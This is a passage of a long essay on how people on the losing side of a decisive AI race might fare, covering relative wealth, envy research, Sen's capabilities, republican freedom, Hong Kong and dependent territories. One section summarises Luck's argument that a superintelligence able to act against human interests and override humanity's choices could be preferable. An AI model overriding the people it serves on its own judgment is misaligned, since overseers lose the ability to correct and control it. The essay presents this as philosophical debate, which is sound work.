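*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". Growth can't give everybody more power over everybody else, as it can with houses and medicine. A ruler who wants obedience loses it by setting the losers free, however rich the world is. In the 2018 talk, Drexler treats ending poverty as the easier task, since even the poorest people could have spacecraft while billionaires had starships, and preventing oppression as the harder one. The low cost of generosity is therefore a better reason to expect that the losers would be well fed than that they would be free. Some rulers would want comfortable and grateful subjects,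 but others would enjoy seeing old enemies poor.

Some goods would also stay scarce. Rendall and colleagues think that scarcity might largely disappear as a cause of conflict, but they also point to Jens Jørund Tyssedal's *The Mirage of Abundance*, whose subtitle says that AI cannot end scarcity. Factories cannot produce a second Jerusalem or Kashmir Valley, and only one country can be the most powerful. Even in a world of plenty, people could lose their homes if the winner regards the place where they live as sacred or rightfully its own. Most of the losers don't live in such places, so this kind of scarcity would matter much less to them than a shortage of food or energy.

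### A promised share and one the losers can enforce

A winner that gives the losers 1% can later reduce their share. If a new leader cut it to 0.01%, the losers would go from having 20 times their old resources to having only a fifth of their old resources. The winner would gain only another 0.01 of utility, so it would have little reason to do this, but the losers could not stop it. To stay well off, they would need every new leader to keep putting enough weight on their welfare for as long as the advantage lasted.

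In January 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander made light of fears about a permanent underclass in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He joked that because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, the worst outcome for an ordinary person is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Many people keep such pledges, but a person who depends on one has no claim to the wealth if the donor dies or chooses another cause.

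A legal claim, such as shares in the winner's AI companies, looks more solid but could still fail. *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive superintelligence, and *Dos Capital* quotes Yudkowsky's comparison of such rights to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Both concern AI that ignores human law. A human winner might keep its courts and respect contracts, especially those of its own citizens, but foreigners would hold their property only as long as the winner's government let them. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, which Russia legally owned.

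Whether people can sell their claims also matters. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* criticises a scenario in which people receive permanent rights to resources in space, some sell them, and the buyers' families end up far above a permanent underclass that is "rich by 2026 standards". The post objects that such rights need not be tradable. The same choice would arise with a fund for a defeated country. If its citizens could sell their shares, a generation in need of money might leave its descendants with nothing, even if the winner kept every promise.

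The losers could enforce their share if they kept weapons that the winner feared or controlled something it couldn't replace, but then the winner's advantage wouldn't be decisive. The winner could also build the restraint into the AI itself, as in the proposal for an American superintelligence that refuses to attack other nations. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI might help countries make binding commitments. To rely on such a commitment, the losers would have to be able to check that the AI contained the restraint and that the winner couldn't later retrain or replace it, because a restraint the winner can remove is no more binding than a promise.

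Any such arrangement would be much easier to make before anyone wins. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already quite democratic did not. Norwegians could insist on a share of the oil money because they could vote before it began to arrive. Countries that expect to lose an AI race can't vote in the winner's country, but until somebody wins they can still bargain, for example by offering to slow down their own AI projects.

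## Being rich in absolute terms but far behind the winner

In the earlier example, losers who got 1% of a world economy that had grown a thousandfold became 20 times richer, while the winner became 1,980 times richer. A family on the losing side that now lives on $60,000 a year would have $1.2 million, while a similar family on the winning side would have nearly $119 million. That ratio of 99 to 1 is close to the gap in average income between the United States and the Democratic Republic of Congo today, but the losers would be rich by any current standard.

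People who think this gap would harm the losers could mean that the losers would feel worse because others had more, or that falling behind would stop them from doing things they could do before, even if they owned just as much. They could also think inequality is bad in itself, whether or not it makes anyone unhappy or limits what anyone can do. A person can accept any of these claims and reject the others.

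### Unhappiness about other people's money

The economist Erzo Luttmer tested the claim about feelings in a 2005 study of American neighbourhoods. He used a survey that interviewed thousands of people in the late 1980s and again a few years later, and matched each person to the average earnings in their area. Each area had at least 100,000 residents. Among people with the same income, those in richer areas were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as a similar fall in a person's own income. Because the survey followed the same people over time, Luttmer could check that the result wasn't caused by unhappy people moving to rich areas. The effect was larger for people who spent more time with their neighbours.

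The effect of other people's wealth seems to depend on how close they live. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) uses Gallup surveys of Americans and finds that people do better when their immediate neighbours are rich and worse when the wider region is. It considers four ways other people's income could affect someone: better public services, a higher cost of living, hopes of future income, and envy or goodwill. A foreign winner wouldn't pay for the losers' schools unless it chose to, but its buyers could still push up the price of the losers' land and energy. Its success would also give the losers little hope of higher incomes if they had no way to follow.

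Some people would give up a lot of money to be ahead. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students and staff at Harvard's school of public health. One question offered a choice between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income and the higher rank. Far fewer made the same kind of choice about holidays, where most wanted more weeks off. The choices were hypothetical, the group was unusual, and the "others" were members of their own society, not foreigners.

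### Does growth make countries happier?

If people mostly care about their rank among their neighbours, making everyone in a country richer should do little for their happiness, because their neighbours get richer too. The economist Richard Easterlin described a pattern like this in 1974. Richer people are happier than poorer people, and richer countries are happier than poorer ones, but countries don't seem to get happier over the long run as they get richer. Economists still argue about whether this "Easterlin paradox" is real.

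In *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor (2026) defends the paradox with work that he and Easterlin did on up to 123 countries. They found no meaningful link between a country's long-run growth rate and its long-run trend in happiness, even among 71 less developed countries. Nigeria's income per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet its average life satisfaction fell. By their largest estimate, a country would have to grow one percentage point faster every year for about 100 years to gain one point of happiness.

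That sounds tiny, but the losers in this example gain far more than an extra point of growth. Growing one percentage point faster for 100 years makes a country about 2.7 times richer than it would otherwise have been. Becoming 20 times richer is like multiplying income by 2.7 three times, so the same estimate implies a gain of about three points on a ten-point scale, which would be enormous. The true figure could easily be much lower, since this was the largest of several estimates and hardly any country has grown 20-fold while researchers were measuring its happiness. But a relationship too weak to matter for ordinary economic policy could still matter a great deal when incomes rise 20-fold.

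Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers rejected the Easterlin paradox in 2008. They found that doubling income is associated with a rise in life satisfaction of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, both among people within a country and between countries. If people cared mainly about their rank among compatriots, the differences between countries should be much smaller. Stevenson and Wolfers also found that happiness tends to rise as countries grow richer. On their figures, people who became 20 times richer would gain about one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of their country's present range to about the top sixth.

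Part of the disagreement is about which changes to count. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so data covering only a few years can make growth look more beneficial than it is. O'Connor therefore wants at least ten years of data, and treats 13 formerly communist "transition economies" separately because their surveys began after their economies had collapsed and so recorded only the recovery. Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, accepted this method but found that the paradox largely disappears if one more country is counted as a transition economy, or if the data end in 2020 instead of 2019. A result that depends on one country is weak evidence that growth does nothing for happiness. The effect of growth on happiness is most doubtful in rich countries, where the Economics Observatory also reports no significant link between income growth and happiness growth.

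The surveys may also miss gains in well-being, because someone who answers "7 out of 10" today may have a better life in mind than someone who gave that answer in 1950. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik (2026) used Americans' ratings of their past lives to correct for this and concluded that well-being in the United States had risen substantially since the 1950s. If they are right, flat happiness scores partly reflect rising standards for what counts as a 7, and people who became 20 times richer could be much better off without giving a higher score.

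Even if the paradox is real, comparison may not be its cause. O'Connor also discusses pollution, congestion and declining trust, and mentions that in China, rising unemployment and a weaker welfare state may have cancelled the gains from growth. None of these would depend on how rich a foreign winner was, and the losers could avoid some of them by managing their own growth better.

### How much envy it would take

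A formula shows when the winner's wealth would outweigh the losers' gains. Suppose a person's well-being is ln(own income) − *a* × ln(average income of the comparison group), where *a* measures how much they mind other people's income. If *a* is 0, only their own income matters, and if it is 1, only the ratio of their income to the group's average matters.

If a loser becomes 20 times richer while the world average rises 1,000-fold, their well-being changes by ln(20) − *a* × ln(1,000), or about 3.00 − 6.91*a*, which is negative if *a* is above about 0.43. If they compare themselves only with compatriots, who are also 20 times richer, the change is 3.00 × (1 − *a*), which is positive for any *a* below 1.

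| *a* | Change in well-being, compared with the world | Change in well-being, compared with compatriots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.00 | +3.00 |
| 0.2 | +1.61 | +2.40 |
| 0.43 | About 0 | +1.71 |
| 0.6 | −1.15 | +1.20 |
| 0.8 | −2.53 | +0.60 |
| 1 | −3.91 | 0 |

Solnick and Hemenway's question gives a rough idea of *a*. Under this formula, a person with an *a* of one third would be indifferent between their two worlds. About half of respondents chose each world, so the typical respondent's *a* was near one third. At that value, a loser who compared themselves with the whole world would still gain about 0.69, as much as from doubling their income while everyone else's stayed the same. Luttmer's results imply a much higher *a*, close to 1, but only for comparisons with people living nearby.

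The formula becomes hard to believe when *a* is high and the comparison group is the world. At 0.8, becoming 20 times richer would be as bad as losing 92% of one's income while nobody else's changed. The family with $1.2 million a year would be as badly off as if its income had fallen to less than $5,000 in today's economy. It might resent the winner bitterly, but it would have food, heating and a doctor, and most people would prefer that to going hungry. Once a distant winner is far ahead, people probably mind its wealth much less than the formula implies.

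Envy can lower or raise L, the value of losing, depending on whom people compare themselves with. Suppose life today is worth 5 units more than death (an invented figure), so that a person would want to go on living until their income fell to about 1/150 of its present level. Without envy, L is about 0.64, and it isn't higher because winning makes people so rich. If *a* is 0.6 and everyone compares themselves with the world, L falls to 0.46. If everyone compares themselves only with compatriots, L rises to 0.77, because winners would enjoy their wealth less when all their neighbours were just as rich.

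### Whom the losers would compare themselves with

People mostly compare themselves with those they know. In the European Social Survey, people named colleagues most often when asked whose income they were most likely to compare with their own. People in poor countries don't seem to think much about American salaries.

East Germans compared themselves with richer West Germans partly because they saw them on television, but also because they shared a language, had relatives there and thought of both populations as one people. Losers in America or China would have fewer such ties to the winner, although translation software could make its films and gossip just as easy to follow. Contact could matter more than media. If the winner's officials and tourists lived in the losers' cities and bought the best houses there, they would be like the richer neighbours in Luttmer's study.

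Losers might also compare themselves with their own past. Americans are used to living in the richest large country, and many Chinese people expect their country to regain a central place in the world. Citizens of a small country that has never been a leading power would have less status to lose. The same defeat could therefore hurt an American more than a Malian, even though the Malian would remain poorer.

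Losers might compare themselves partly with compatriots and partly with the world average, which would include the winner. For someone who cares a lot about rank, with an *a* of 0.8, becoming 20 times richer would lower well-being if the world average had more than about a fifth of the weight in that comparison. For someone with an *a* of 0.4, it would raise well-being however much weight the world average had.

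### When having less means being able to do less

The economist Amartya Sen thought that relative poverty could matter even to someone who felt no envy. He judged a standard of living by a person's capabilities, meaning what they can do. For example, a bicycle is valuable because it lets someone get around, so it doesn't help a person who can't ride it. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), Sen argued that poverty is absolute when we measure it in capabilities, but that the goods a person needs to escape it often depend on what others have.

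Sen took an example from Adam Smith, who wrote that even the poorest respectable person in 18th-century England would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. They needed the shoes because everyone else had them, but they wanted to avoid shame altogether, not just to be less ashamed than their neighbours. Sen also pointed out that where most families own cars, the buses may be so poor that a family without a car can't get around, although it could have managed well without one in a poorer society. He added that a child may need a television to keep up with schoolwork in Britain or Ireland but not in Tanzania.

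Having less than others doesn't always make someone poor. Sen thought it absurd to call someone poor because they could buy only one Cadillac a day when others could buy two. The family with $1.2 million a year could afford whatever its own society expected of it if everyone else in its country were equally rich. The winner's wealth would limit the family's capabilities only if the two societies were connected, for instance if schools, banks or courts abroad came to assume that everyone had an AI system that the losers couldn't get.

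Peacock, writing on Sen, uses the phrase "affluent poor" for people who have plenty by ordinary standards but lack the means to join in the life of their community or avoid shame in it. Whether someone in a defeated country would be poor in Sen's sense depends on which community they need to take part in. Shopkeepers might never need to take part in the winner's society, but scientists, exporters and diplomats would, and they could become poor in this sense even if they lived in large houses.

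### Having enough

The claim that inequality is bad in itself matters less for L than the other two, because L measures what losing is worth to the losers. If the winner burned most of its fortune, the gap would shrink, but nobody would be better off. An egalitarian might call that an improvement in one respect, but it would be odd to say the losers had gained anything.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt went further in the 1987 essay "Equality as a Moral Ideal". Frankfurt thought the moral aim should be for everyone to have enough, and that once everyone does, it doesn't matter morally if some have more. In one of his examples, ten people share 40 units of a resource, and each needs five to survive. If they split it equally, each person gets four units and they all die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. Frankfurt also worried that watching what others have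 distracts people from working out what they want for themselves.

If Frankfurt is right, and the losers have enough, their distance from the winner shouldn't matter much. But it is hard to decide what is enough. Frankfurt tied it to whether a person could reasonably be content, which depends on their aims. A small fraction of what the winner could give would be enough for someone who wants to raise a family and play the violin, but it might not be for someone who wants to do frontier physics research, if only the winner's laboratories were close to the frontier. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, argues that the doctrine can be rescued only by giving extra weight to people who are worse off, which brings back some of the concern for equality that Frankfurt wanted to remove.

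### Life on the permanent periphery

Leicht's 2026 essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery* gives the fullest description of losers who are rich but far behind the winner. It is about the 193 or so countries that have no frontier AI developer to tax or regulate. Leicht assumes that AI keeps improving, that American companies take most of the profits, and that AI comes to dominate both the economy and statecraft. Americans who lost their jobs could still vote for a share of the profits, but foreigners couldn't.

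In Leicht's account, a country such as France or Japan ends up on the periphery by protecting its own economy, without anyone conquering it. Its government fears depending on American AI, so it tells civil servants and then companies to use worse domestic systems. Those companies become uncompetitive and need protection too, and protection spreads to more of the economy. The country can still make 2026-era goods for itself and export a few things, perhaps machines, suits or holidays, but these buy a shrinking share of the world economy. People there keep getting richer and healthier at about the pace of the last two centuries, so they would be doing well by today's standards, though they would fall further behind every year.

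Leicht thinks this seems acceptable only because people can't imagine how extraordinary life at the centre might become, with spaceships, nanotechnology and personalised medicine. He writes that those on the periphery "wouldn't benefit, and they wouldn't get a say." But elsewhere in the essay he expects some trade and some of the new technology to reach them eventually.

Leicht compares these countries to an 18th-century society that kept improving its sailing ships and skipped the Industrial Revolution. At first its people might feel wise when they heard about the misery in Manchester. Later their navy would meet steamships it couldn't fight, leaving them at another country's mercy. They would learn that foreign peasants could all afford new clothes, and would feel poor although their own clothes were no worse than before. They would also hear of penicillin and learn that their children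 were dying of infections that children elsewhere survived.

For some purposes, merely good AI wouldn't be enough for the periphery. Leicht argues that in hacking and financial trading, where AI systems compete directly, how good a system must be depends on its opponent. A bank whose defences would be superb today could be helpless against a better attacker. Sen's point applies here too, because if attackers' AI improved faster than the bank's defences, people's savings could become less safe in absolute terms even though those defences improved every year.

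The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) is more hopeful about countries without frontier developers, arguing that using AI well matters as much as inventing it. It cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3% of people in the countries covered used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the heaviest users, while the United States ranked 24th. But people in Singapore can use foreign AI only as long as its owners let them.

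### Access to the best models in 2026

Leicht reports that the United States began to restrict that access in 2026. In April, the American AI company Anthropic announced its Mythos model but didn't release it to the public. The Council on Foreign Relations confirms that Anthropic feared others would use the model for cyberattacks, so it gave a group of organisations a preview to help them improve their defences. According to Leicht, the first group included no foreign companies or governments, and when Anthropic wanted to expand it, the US government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power.

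OpenAI, another American developer, then limited the release of its cybersecurity model Daybreak. According to Leicht, an executive order then gave the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. Soon afterwards, the Trump administration used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity. This effectively cut off global access to Claude Fable 5, the leading model at the time.

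A head start of two months, which a few American firms had by late May, wouldn't leave anyone permanently behind. The restrictions were also fairly well justified, since a model that can break into hospitals and power stations is dangerous in the wrong hands. Leicht worries that such delays could become normal, and that two months would matter more once models did valuable research. The United States was also restricting access for friendly countries whose money, bases and chipmaking machines it still needed. A dominant winner would have even less reason to share its best systems.

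Leicht advises middle powers to bargain for access to AI now, for example by hosting American data centres in exchange for guaranteed use of the models that run in them. He admits that this means depending heavily on another country.

### Cures that exist somewhere else

Knowledge is easy to copy, which is the best reason to expect a smaller gap in living standards than in wealth. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* points out that one person's use of information takes nothing away from anyone else. A winner that discovered a cure for cancer could publish the recipe and still use it. Improvements in health have spread this way before. O'Connor reports Easterlin's view that life expectancy rose in one country after another as sanitation and medical methods reached them, and that the improvement didn't depend on economic growth.

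Poor countries can wait years for a new technology even when it is cheap to produce. Doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with effective combinations of drugs in 1996, at more than $10,000 a year per patient. Most Africans with HIV couldn't get them. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination for $350 a year, which showed that the high prices came much more from patents than from the cost of making the pills. AIDS kept killing more than a million Africans a year for most of that decade, before aid programmes and cheap generic drugs reached most patients. More than 30 million people worldwide now take the treatment.

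That history is encouraging about the long run, but the losers of an AI race might have no equivalent of Cipla. Chemists can copy a pill by analysing it, but they can't copy an AI system that they reach only through the winner's servers. If medicine came to depend on such a system to design a treatment for each patient, the winner could cut off access overnight. Withholding medicine would gain the winner very little, though, and its own citizens might be ashamed of it, so a deliberate refusal seems less likely than a slow and careless delay like the one with HIV drugs.

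A person who dies because the winner hasn't shared a cure suffers absolute deprivation, because a decent life requires health, whatever others have. The deprivation may look relative because the patient is no sicker than before the winner found the cure, but the patient already lacked health then. Sen lists the ability to "escape avoidable disease" among the most basic capabilities. The discovery makes the disease avoidable, so someone is now responsible for the death, and the patient's family would know it.

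Ageing is a harder case. Suppose the winner's citizens stopped growing old, while the losers still died at about 85 after healthy and comfortable lives. Few people now think that someone who dies at 85 was deprived, but L compares losing with winning. If a person cared only about further years of healthy life, and expected 40 more after losing and 400 after winning, their L would be 0.1, even though they would live as long after losing as they expect to today.

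## Living well under a power one cannot remove

Suppose the winner shared its cures and some of its wealth, and mostly left the losers' daily lives alone. The losers would be rich, healthy and safe, but they could not vote the winner out, overthrow it or move beyond its reach. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", giving countries a common superior for the first time. Philosophers disagree about whether people in that position would have lost almost nothing or most of what made their lives worth living.

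### Why a kind master is still a master

*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) implies that they would have lost their freedom, however well the winner treated them. "Republican" here refers to the Roman republic, where a free person was someone without a master. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is free in a choice only if every option is open, including the ones the person doesn't want.
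2. An option isn't really open if someone else can close it whenever they like, because the person then needs their permission to take it.
3. A kind master can close a slave's options at will, even if the master never does.
4. So the slave of a kind master is unfree.

Thomas Hobbes would have rejected the first premise, because he thought that people lose freedom only when something stops them from doing what they want to do. On that view, a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison, which is hard to believe.

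The second premise is more controversial. Pettit imagines a person facing several open doors and a doorkeeper who can shut any of them. Even if the person takes the door they like best, they do so only because the doorkeeper lets them. This counts as domination only if the doorkeeper's power is unchecked. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

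A winner with a decisive strategic advantage would clearly satisfy the third premise. Joseph Priestley made a similar point in 1769 about Britain's lightly taxed American colonies, arguing that the power that let England take one penny from the colonists would also let it take their last penny.

The conclusion is that the losers would be unfree, but that leaves open how bad their unfreedom would be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, republicans still have to work out how much non-domination matters compared with other goods. That is the main question for L.

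### The contented slave

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that a slave who feels no grievance is still unfree. Someone who learns years later that another person had unchecked power over them will recognise that they were less free than they thought. Similarly, a slave who avoids beatings by learning to read the master's moods is better off, but it would be odd to say that the slave is becoming free.

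The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks the real complaint is about inferiority. He thinks a person becomes someone's inferior only if the relationship registers with them, for example because the stronger person uses the power or the weaker one submits to it. In his view, only individual people can be superiors, and inferiority is less objectionable when it is easy to leave. If he is right, a foreign state that the losers never met would wrong them less than officials who expected them to bow, whereas Pettit's view implies that the absence of officials would change little.

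Slavery may be a misleading test of either view. Slaves can lose their children, their wages and their lives, so people's horror at slavery doesn't show which part of it they object to. A lightly governed colony is closer to what the losers would face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one whose imperial rulers rarely interfere. The colonists win independence, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. Most people would say that the colonists had become freer, even though the new government interferes with them more. But it isn't obvious that their lives have improved, especially if the new laws are bad.

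### When does a slave stop being a slave?

*The Tale of the Slave* (Nozick, 1974) describes nine cases, starting with a slave at the mercy of a brutal master. The master gradually becomes kinder and demands less work. By the fifth case, the slave can live in the city and work for wages, but must send back three-sevenths of them. The master can change that share, recall the slave in an emergency or forbid risky hobbies such as mountain climbing. In the sixth, the master hands these powers to his 10,000 other slaves, who decide everything by voting. In the remaining cases, they let the slave join their discussions, then count the slave's vote if theirs are tied, and finally count it along with their own. Nozick asks which step ended the slavery.

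Essential Scholars (2023) takes the point to be that the slave is still very much unfree at the end. A republican could reply that the last step can end the slavery if the voters share control equally and can challenge decisions that harm them.

If the other 10,000 people voted by tossing coins, one person's vote would break a tie only about 0.8% of the time. Voters are safer than this suggests because many others share their interests and would vote against the same abuses, but a permanent minority lacks that protection. If a victorious China merged the two countries and gave Americans equal votes, they would be about a fifth of the population. If a victorious United States did the same, Chinese people would be about four-fifths of the population, so Washington could hardly offer them equal votes without giving up control. The losers would probably stay between Nozick's fifth case and his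 seventh, free to live and work as they liked and perhaps to argue their case, but without a vote.

### If freedom means being left alone

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) says that "negative" freedom depends on how much other people interfere with someone, not on who has the power to interfere. A liberal-minded despot could therefore leave people with more of it than an intrusive democracy does. If the winner mostly left the losers alone, they would lose little negative freedom, and some might gain it.

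Berlin thinks other things matter besides freedom. He says an Egyptian peasant needs clothes or medicine before personal liberty, and more than it. Happiness or peace can make up for lost liberty, "but the loss remains". The losers would already have clothes and medicine, so poverty would give them no reason to put liberty second. Berlin also recognises that people want others to respect their group, which he considers a real need but a different one from liberty. They may even prefer harsh rule by their own nation to mild rule by foreigners. Many patriotic Americans and Chinese would probably mind losing that respect more than any new restriction.

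Some critics think non-domination is only another name for secure non-interference. They would say a kind master is dangerous because the kindness might end. Suppose, for illustration, that the winner treats the losers well but has a 1% chance each year of turning permanently harsh. Over 50 years, there is about a 39% chance that it does. If a year under kind rule is worth 0.95 and a year under harsh rule is worth 0.2, L averages about 0.79 over that period. If the annual chance is 0.1%, the average is about 0.93.

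Pettit accepts that the probability of interference matters, but thinks there is a further reason to object even if that probability is tiny. Two populations could face the same 1% risk of interference, one because its ruler might change his mind and the other because a tyrant might seize power from an elected government. The critics consider them equally badly off, while Pettit thinks the first is worse off because it already has a master.

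Most losers would face some interference from the dominant power. The philosopher Jonah Goldwater argues that supposed cases of domination without interference actually involve interference. Even if he is wrong about some cases, inspections to prevent a rival AI would be interference, although they would prevent something most people have never wanted to do, which is build a superintelligence.

### If only welfare matters

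Someone could also think that having no say matters only through its effects on people's lives. A ruler who doesn't hear about problems might make worse decisions, and people might fear future mistreatment and feel humiliated at having to defer to foreigners. On this view, if none of these things happened, people would lose nothing by having no say.

This view has trouble explaining why people resent a power that treats them well, except by calling the resentment itself a harm. But a life without a master can also be bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community where fixed, publicly known rules regulate every detail of its members' lives. Nobody there has arbitrary power, yet most people wouldn't want to live there, and someone might reasonably prefer a foreign ruler who left them alone.

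### Could domination by a good ruler be acceptable?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow uses Pettit's theory to argue that even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree, because they couldn't stop it if it changed its mind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning applies to God. A good God could still interfere with anyone at will, and nobody could remove him. So people who agree with Sparrow should hope that God doesn't exist, which many of them would find hard to accept.

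Luck then compares two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. In one, a superintelligence that can't act against human interests lets the attack happen. In the other, the superintelligence can act against those interests and stops the attack. The second future is better, although the AI in it dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom rather than as much freedom as possible. Optimal freedom leaves them as free as they can be under a power that interferes only when that is right.

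As support, Luck cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would damage care and intimacy. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children or that a friendly superintelligence would be good overall, and isn't confident it would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. In *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call the approach highly problematic whether or not people understand how the AI works.

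The argument carries over badly to human rulers. It depends on a ruler that knows what is right and does it, but human rulers make mistakes, favour themselves and die, and a good one can't guarantee a good successor. Parents are also a poor model for a dominant winner, since courts can remove children from abusive parents, and children eventually grow up. It may be right, Luck suggests, to dominate a "rogue nation" if nothing else would prevent an atrocity, but Washington and Beijing could each describe the other that way.

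Part of the argument still holds. If the losers were planning a massacre, it would be better if someone could stop them. But that justifies only a power to prevent massacres, not control over everything else. Luck also accepts that even justified domination reduces freedom, so it could still lower L.

An AI that governed fairly and refused unjust orders, even from the winner, would come closer to Luck's friendly ruler, as long as the winner couldn't retrain it.

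### Votes and happiness in Switzerland

The best-known evidence that having a say in politics makes people happier comes from Switzerland, whose 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum. In 2000 the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer compared these rights with the life satisfaction of more than 6,000 residents surveyed in 1992. They scored each canton's rights from 1 (weakest) to 6 (strongest). Each additional point was associated with a rise of about 2.8 percentage points in the share of people who gave their lives the highest rating. The estimated difference between Geneva, which had the weakest rights, and Basel-Landschaft, which had the strongest, was about 11 percentage points.

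Frey and Stutzer tried to separate the value of having a say from the value of better government. Foreign residents of Switzerland benefit from well-run schools and lower taxes but can't vote in its referendums. The link between referendum rights and life satisfaction was about three times as strong among citizens as among foreigners, which suggests that citizens valued the right to take part and not only the results.

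Later work makes this much less certain. French-speaking cantons have weaker referendum rights, and their residents tend to report lower satisfaction for other reasons. In 2008 David Dorn, Justina Fischer and two other economists used newer surveys, accounted more fully for language and religion, and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction. In 2007 the same team found that people in more democratic countries were happier even after similar adjustments, but happy societies may also find it easier to stay democratic.

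Even if Frey and Stutzer were right, their result wouldn't show what it is like to have no say at all, because Geneva is a democracy too. Switzerland's foreign residents may be more informative. They now make up more than a quarter of the population, and most moved there knowing they couldn't vote in national elections. Good wages and safe streets were evidently worth that to them. However, they can usually go home if Switzerland treats them badly.

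### Territories that chose not to be independent

Some whole societies have made a similar choice. In the 2014 book *Surpassing the Sovereign State*, the political scientist David Rezvani studied about 50 partially independent territories, which govern much of their own affairs but share sovereignty with a larger state, and found that they tend to be richer and more secure than comparable sovereign states. Bermuda, a British territory, has one of the highest incomes in the world, and in 1995 its voters rejected independence by about three to one.

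Partial independence doesn't necessarily cause this wealth. Rich territories may stay because the arrangement already suits them, while poor and resentful ones leave. Several of the richest also profit from low taxes that attract money from larger countries, and the whole defeated world couldn't do that at once.

These territories also have more control than they seem to. Bermudians could vote on independence, and the Cook Islands can end their association with New Zealand. Most people in such territories can move to the larger state or hold its passport. The larger states answer to their own voters and courts, and other governments can embarrass them. Rezvani distinguishes territories with credible guarantees of self-rule from those whose autonomy is a sham.

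When those protections fail, life under partial independence can be very different. In 2009 Britain suspended the elected government of the Turks and Caicos Islands after a corruption inquiry and ruled directly for about three years. Many islanders may have welcomed that. But between the late 1960s and 1973, Britain removed the entire population of the Chagos Islands, some 1,500 to 2,000 people, to make room for an American military base. Britain and the United States were both democracies, and neither needed the islanders' consent. Average incomes for dependent territories don't include the Chagossians.

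A dominant winner could remove each of these protections. It wouldn't need the losers' consent to its rule. They would have nowhere to go outside its power, and no other state could pressure it. Checks inside the winning country might remain, if its own leaders hadn't used AI to escape them.

### Hong Kong since 2020

Hong Kong is a rare example of a rich society that lost political freedoms quickly and stayed rich. Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020. The next year it cut directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and required officials to vet every candidate. Turnout fell from 58% in 2016 to 30% in the first election under the new rules.

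Incomes held up. Output per head rose from about $48,000 in 2019 to about $54,000 in 2024, although the economy hardly grew after inflation. The pandemic, higher interest rates and China's property slump probably explain much of the weak growth.

Many people left Hong Kong. Britain opened a special visa for Hongkongers in January 2021, and more than 150,000 people, about 2% of Hong Kong's population, had arrived on it by early 2025. Others went to Canada, Australia and Taiwan. People who gave up their jobs and left elderly parents behind must have cared a lot about what Hong Kong was losing, although strict pandemic rules and worries about schools also influenced some of them. Most people stayed, but this doesn't mean they cared little, because moving is expensive and not everyone had a visa. New arrivals, largely from mainland China, later replaced much of the lost population.

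Hongkongers' reported well-being barely changed after the city lost freedoms. In the Gallup surveys used by the World Happiness Report, they rated their lives at about 5.4 out of 10 on average in 2016–2018 and about 5.5 in 2022–2024. People in Singapore, which is also rich and has long restricted political opposition, averaged about 6.6 in the later period. Housing costs, long working hours and other differences between the two cities seem to affect these scores more than Hong Kong's loss of freedoms.

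The flat average could still hide a loss. Some of the unhappiest people emigrated, so the later surveys missed them. Others may have become more guarded with telephone interviewers. The earlier years are also a poor baseline, because they led up to the violent conflict of 2019. A study in *The Lancet* found probable depression in about 11% of adults that year, compared with about 2% in 2009–2014. The end of the unrest may have improved people's lives even as they lost political freedom.

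Hong Kong also differs from a world under a dominant winner because its critics could still flee to countries that Beijing didn't control. The city's government wanted foreign banks and skilled workers to stay, which gave it a reason to keep life pleasant for people who avoided politics. A winner whose AI did the banking would have less reason to keep life pleasant for them.

### Contentment and lowered hopes

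People who can't get something often stop wanting it, like the fox who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. Philosophers call desires that adjust in this way adaptive preferences. Sen gave an example from Bengal in 1944, the year after the famine. In a survey near Calcutta, nearly half of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one in 40 widows did. The widows were probably no healthier, but they seem to have learned to expect less.

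The losers might similarly report satisfaction because they had given up hope of governing themselves. Some of that adjustment would improve their lives. A person who stops brooding over a lost war and takes up gardening may really be happier, and it would be patronising to insist otherwise. But on both Berlin's and Pettit's views, adjusting wouldn't make the losers freer.

Contentment can also be a pretence. American slaveholders often claimed that their slaves were happy, and some slaves told visitors the same. During the Civil War, when Union armies came close enough to offer an escape, perhaps half a million people fled to them. Their contentment could be tested this way only because they had somewhere to flee. If a winner controlled the whole world, people might never find out how many of the losers were pretending.

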